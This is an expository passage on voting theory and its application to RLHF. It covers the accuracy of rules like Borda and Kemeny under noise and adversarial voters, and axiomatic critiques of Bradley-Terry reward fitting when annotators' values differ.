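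Suppose first that all the estimates are equally noisy and that voters with many conversations do not rely too heavily on any one of them. Pairwise-majority consistent rules, the modal ranking rule and the Borda count are then all accurate in the limit for any network. Correlation between votes has little effect on their accuracy because voters with few conversations share information with only a few others, and voters with many conversations have enough information to be right almost every time.

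Plurality can return the wrong ranking however many voters there are. Suppose the true ranking is abc and all the voters but one talk to each other. As their number grows, they all become nearly certain to report abc. The remaining voter has only one conversation, so is poorly informed and sometimes reports cab. When that happens and the others all report abc, c has one first-place vote and b has none, so plurality ranks c above b and returns acb.

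The Borda count and the modal ranking rule can also fail if some alternatives are harder to judge than others. In one example, a, b and c have true qualities of 9, 7 and 3, but the estimates have standard deviations of 17, 2 and 1. A voter who estimates each quality once ranks a above b with probability 0.55, a above c with probability 0.64, and b above c with probability 0.96. On average, a gets 1.18 Borda points per vote and b gets 1.42, so with enough votes the Borda count puts b first, even though the majority is correct on every pair. Procaccia and colleagues proved that pairwise-majority consistent rules remain accurate in the limit of many votes when the amount of noise varies in this way, as long as it has an upper bound.

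These results depend on separate conversations giving independent information. Suppose instead that each person starts with an opinion, and everyone else then copies the initial opinion of the person at the center of the network. The copied votes are identical, so any reasonable rule that ignores who cast each vote will return that opinion, even if it is wrong. Someone who knows the network can do better, because the central person has heard from everyone else and casts a well-informed vote.

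When most people share a misconception, collecting more votes of the same kind will not correct it, but also asking voters to predict how others will vote might. *SP-Rank* (2026) tests a method that uses these predictions to favor answers that are more popular than voters expected. Participants ranked four or five alternatives at a time from lists of 36 or 50. For paintings, one of three subjects tested, the correlation between the combined ranking and the true one rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

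### Voters who mean to mislead

Some voters may report a false ranking on purpose. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume that honest votes come from a Mallows model, but that an adversary sees them all and can replace up to a share ε of them with any rankings. They warn that a single outlier can badly distort a maximum likelihood estimator. Under the Kemeny rule, one vote can change the result only when it is close, but a small group can be enough to change it in other cases. If p is 0.6, about 60% of honest voters order two neighboring alternatives correctly, so replacing just over 10% of the votes can reverse the majority, and if p is 0.51, the share needed falls to just over 1%.

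Liu and Moitra proved that an efficient method can limit the error when ε is below 0.1. They measure error as the square root of the sum of squared differences between each alternative's estimated and true positions. With enough votes, this error is at most a constant times ε ln(1/ε)/(1 − φ), however many alternatives there are. No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because two similar ground truths produce nearly the same distribution of votes, and an adversary can disguise one as the other by changing only a few votes.

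Their method estimates the average position of each alternative in the honest votes and sorts the alternatives by it. Using the ordinary average would give the Borda count, which a coordinated group can distort. They instead use a robust average, which relies on how much honest votes should vary. A group of false votes large enough to move the average also tends to make the votes vary more than they should. Predicting the variation accurately requires knowing the true ranking, so the method starts with a rough estimate of the ranking, then improves its estimates of the variation and the ranking in turn.

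The proof requires about (m/ε)² votes, times logarithmic factors. For m = 10 alternatives and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 votes before those factors. The proof also assumes that the honest votes follow the Mallows model, which the Mechanical Turk results give some reason to doubt.

The error-correcting approach needs no such model, but its guarantee gets weaker as the list of alternatives gets longer. If 10% of voters exactly reverse a ranking of ten alternatives, they add 4.5 pairs to the average error, which adds 9 pairs to the 2t guarantee. With 30 alternatives, the same share of voters adds 87 pairs to the guarantee.

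## Whether the approach fits human feedback for AI

Companies that train AI models also collect noisy comparisons from people, and usually combine them as if they were evidence of a single truth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward function, which gives every response a score. They then train the model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

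The reward function usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response x to response y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Developers fit the reward function to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood. When 55 of Condorcet's 100 voters choose a over b, the fit gives a a reward 0.2 higher than b's.

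The Bradley-Terry model, like Condorcet's, assumes that everyone perceives the same underlying truth and that anyone who chooses the response with the lower reward has made a random error. Unlike Condorcet's voters, who are equally accurate on every pair, Bradley-Terry annotators are more accurate when the rewards are further apart. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Procaccia co-wrote, describes RLHF as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. The survey adds that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

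### Questions of fact and questions of value

Procaccia does not think the truth-seeking view suits AI alignment in general. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors argue that maximum likelihood makes sense when people are estimating a common truth, but that on alignment questions people can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". In that case, there is no true ranking for a rule to recover. They propose judging rules instead by axioms, requirements that any reasonable collective ranking should meet. Conitzer and other researchers make a similar case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024).

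Some comparisons have a checkable answer, such as which of two solutions to an arithmetic problem is correct. Condorcet's reasoning applies to these if annotators make independent errors and are right more often than wrong.

The best length for a summary, by contrast, is a matter of preference. Some readers want every detail and others want a single line, and no evidence would show either group to be wrong. Many comparisons involve both facts and values. One answer to a medical question may be more accurate and the other kinder, and researchers cannot tell from an annotator's choice which quality decided it.

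### How a fitted reward can overrule everyone

Ge and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry fitting against two axioms. The first, Pareto optimality, requires x to rank above y if everyone prefers x to y. The second is pairwise-majority consistency, which the Kemeny rule and Copeland's method satisfy. They assumed that the reward is linear (a weighted sum of known numerical features of the response) and that each voter's ranking also comes from some set of weights. Developers can take such features from a language model's internal representation of a response and fit only the weights.

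They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can then violate both axioms. The proof uses six responses: a, b and c, and a slightly shifted copy of each. In the version below, two thirds of the voters give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and the other third give them −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
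| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c. Everyone prefers c′, but the fitted reward is higher for c. (The paper gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put c above c′. Weights of 1 and 4 produce the ranking that the proof needs.)

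This happens because the fit gives most of the weight to the first feature. With a, b and c alone, two thirds of voters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer a to c. The best fit for these equal majorities spaces the three rewards evenly. The first feature is evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so it receives all the weight. Adding the copies changes the weights only slightly, to about 0.42 and 0.09. Compared with c, c′ has 0.1 less of the first feature and 0.05 more of the second, so it loses 0.042 in reward from the first and gains only 0.004 from the second.

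For c′ to score higher than c, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. This would worsen the fit to the other 14 pairs more than it would improve the fit to this one. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to spending a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, any large difference in reward fits some of them badly, which keeps the weights small. The weights then mostly reflect comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, which is not true of the comparison between c and c′.

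The difference in reward is only 0.04, but training can magnify its effect. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each response's original probability by e^(kr), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward and k sets how strongly the developers pursue reward. If k is 50, the ratio of c's probability to that of c′ grows more than sixfold.

The theorem covers a broad class of convex loss functions, so replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another in that class does not help. Ge and colleagues also considered penalizing the reward function only when it disagrees with a majority. This restores pairwise-majority consistency, but no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality. Even the Kemeny rule violates Pareto optimality when limited to the rankings that a linear reward can produce.

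Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO (Pareto optimality). It allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by a majority, then fills each later place in the same way. In the example it returns the majority's ranking: a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The rule satisfies both axioms, and a computer can apply it efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule trains better models. The rule also determines only the ranking of the responses compared. Many sets of weights can produce that ranking, and they may rank new responses differently.

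One objection is that a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but say that a method that can ignore unanimous agreement falls below a standard that every common voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that unanimity is more likely when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A method that ignores unanimous agreement in that setting can give a response a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

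### Without the linear restriction

The Pareto violation comes from the restriction on the reward function. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia showed in 2020 that Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality when each response's reward can take any value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied an older result to RLHF, showing that the unrestricted fit ranks responses by Borda count.

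The proof starts from the best fit, where the share of comparisons that the model predicts a response will win equals the share it actually wins. Otherwise, changing the response's reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so its overall share of wins is also higher. That share is its Borda score, provided developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution.

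With three voters, two from the majority and one from the minority, the Borda scores of a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c are 10, 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4. Every voter prefers c′ to c, and c′ scores well above c. But b′ and c′ tie even though two thirds of the voters prefer b′ to c′, so pairwise-majority consistency still fails. Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, and Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland ranking instead.

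An unrestricted reward function has little practical use because it gives no score to responses that nobody has compared. Hollender and Kraiczy studied models between the two extremes and proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their parameters. In their construction for polynomials, the counterexample grows with the degree d. It has d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

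They also found that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the two responses in every comparison are the same distance apart. Real data will not meet these conditions exactly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing which responses to compare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for fitting linear rewards that violated both axioms less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data.

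### What comparisons reveal when annotators differ

A ranking can satisfy Pareto optimality and still serve people poorly on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a paper Procaccia co-wrote, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
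| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but Bradley-Terry fitting ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the short summary and 50.3% with the long one. Two of the three types slightly prefer it to the short summary, and two slightly prefer it to the long one.

If all annotators shared one reward function and followed the Bradley-Terry model, the Borda order would match the true order whichever responses the developers sampled. When annotators differ, the Borda order can depend on the sample. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, no matter how much data there is. They also estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing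 how often each answer was sampled could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions.

No analysis of anonymous comparisons can reliably recover the average reward. Suppose that a third of people prefer x to y by 3 units of reward, and the rest prefer y to x by 0.98. Under the Bradley-Terry model, x wins half the comparisons, although its average reward is 0.35 higher. If we swap x and y, the comparisons still split evenly but y has the higher average, so we cannot tell from the comparisons which option has the higher average reward.

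Having two labels from each annotator helps. If half of annotators choose x 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, a random annotator chooses x with probability 0.5. But the probability that the same annotator chooses x twice is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if every annotator chose it half the time. Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate how much people's rewards vary, and then to correct the fit. The correction is only approximate, and it cannot distinguish a difference in values from a consistent misconception. Telling those apart requires some way to check the answer.

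If someone of every type labels every pair, one can recover the average reward exactly in the limit of unlimited data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing x versus everyone choosing y are e raised to the sum, over the labelers, of x's reward minus y's. Shirali and colleagues therefore fit the reward only to the unanimous cases and discard the rest. They proved that, with more than three types, any method in a large class that trains the model directly on comparisons must discard every case of disagreement if it is to converge to the right answer.

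They tested this on the language model Llama-3-8B, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward fitting agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and fitting to unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. However, they generated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that every person's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and that people choose between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model in which β multiplies the difference in utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest.

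If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), no matter how many people take part. At β = 5, where a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the bound is about 2.5. At β = 1, where the person does so 73% of the time, it is 1.08. Noise is therefore useful here, because people who choose noisily pick a response more often the more they prefer it, which reveals how strongly they feel. That information is lost when people nearly always pick their favorite. In the search for a true ranking, noise only increases the number of votes needed.

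For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. If developers also restrict how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves about β/2 with or without that restriction. It chooses a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution can beat in more than half of comparisons on average. These figures describe worst cases, and a method with the best worst case may still choose badly in other cases. In the summary example, Nash learning also chooses the medium length, because that length narrowly beats both alternatives.

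### Predicting each person's vote

Developers who know which person made each comparison can model people separately and combine the models' predictions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which Procaccia and his co-authors built with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. The system recommends which organization should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, 23 people in all according to Procaccia's lecture slides (2026), each made about 100 comparisons between possible recipients. The system learned a model of each person's preferences from these comparisons. It uses the models to predict how each person would rank hundreds of organizations, then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

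People may disagree about who should get the food, but there is a fact about how each of them would rank the organizations. The predictions are noisy estimates of these true rankings and put about 90% of pairs in the right order. Kahng and colleagues therefore use a separate Mallows model for each voter, centered on that voter's true ranking. They ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result for the predictions as for the true rankings.

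They proved that the Borda count is robust in this sense. If two alternatives' average scores are far enough apart, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. Pairwise-majority consistent rules are not robust, even when the true majorities are large.

For example, suppose there are 30 organizations, and 60% of voters rank x first and y second, while 40% rank y first and x last. Suppose the predictions put neighboring organizations in the right order 80% of the time. In the first group, 80% of predictions keep x above y, which is 48% of all voters. In the second group, x and y are 29 places apart, so the predictions almost never reverse them. The true majority of 60% for x becomes a predicted majority of 52% for y, and more voters make this reversal more certain. On the true rankings, y averages 28.4 Borda points and x 17.4, a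 gap too large for such errors to close.

Caragiannis and colleagues found that pairwise-majority consistent rules need few votes, but in their setting this reversal cannot happen. Errors around a single true ranking shrink the expected majority but never reverse it. When voters have different preferences, errors can weaken one side much more than the other.

The standard of success is also different. Borda is robust because prediction errors rarely change its result. That result puts y first when 60% of voters prefer x, so robustness does not show that Borda is the fairest way to combine the rankings.

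In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez, Procaccia and colleagues write that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They can then summarize a model with one number per feature, which measures how its choices differ on average from random ones. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's benefit from the model. A developer can therefore maximize the average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, and can see how much each limit reduces the benefit to everyone else. They illustrate this with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The method starts from each person's weights,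 which developers generally cannot infer from anonymous comparisons.
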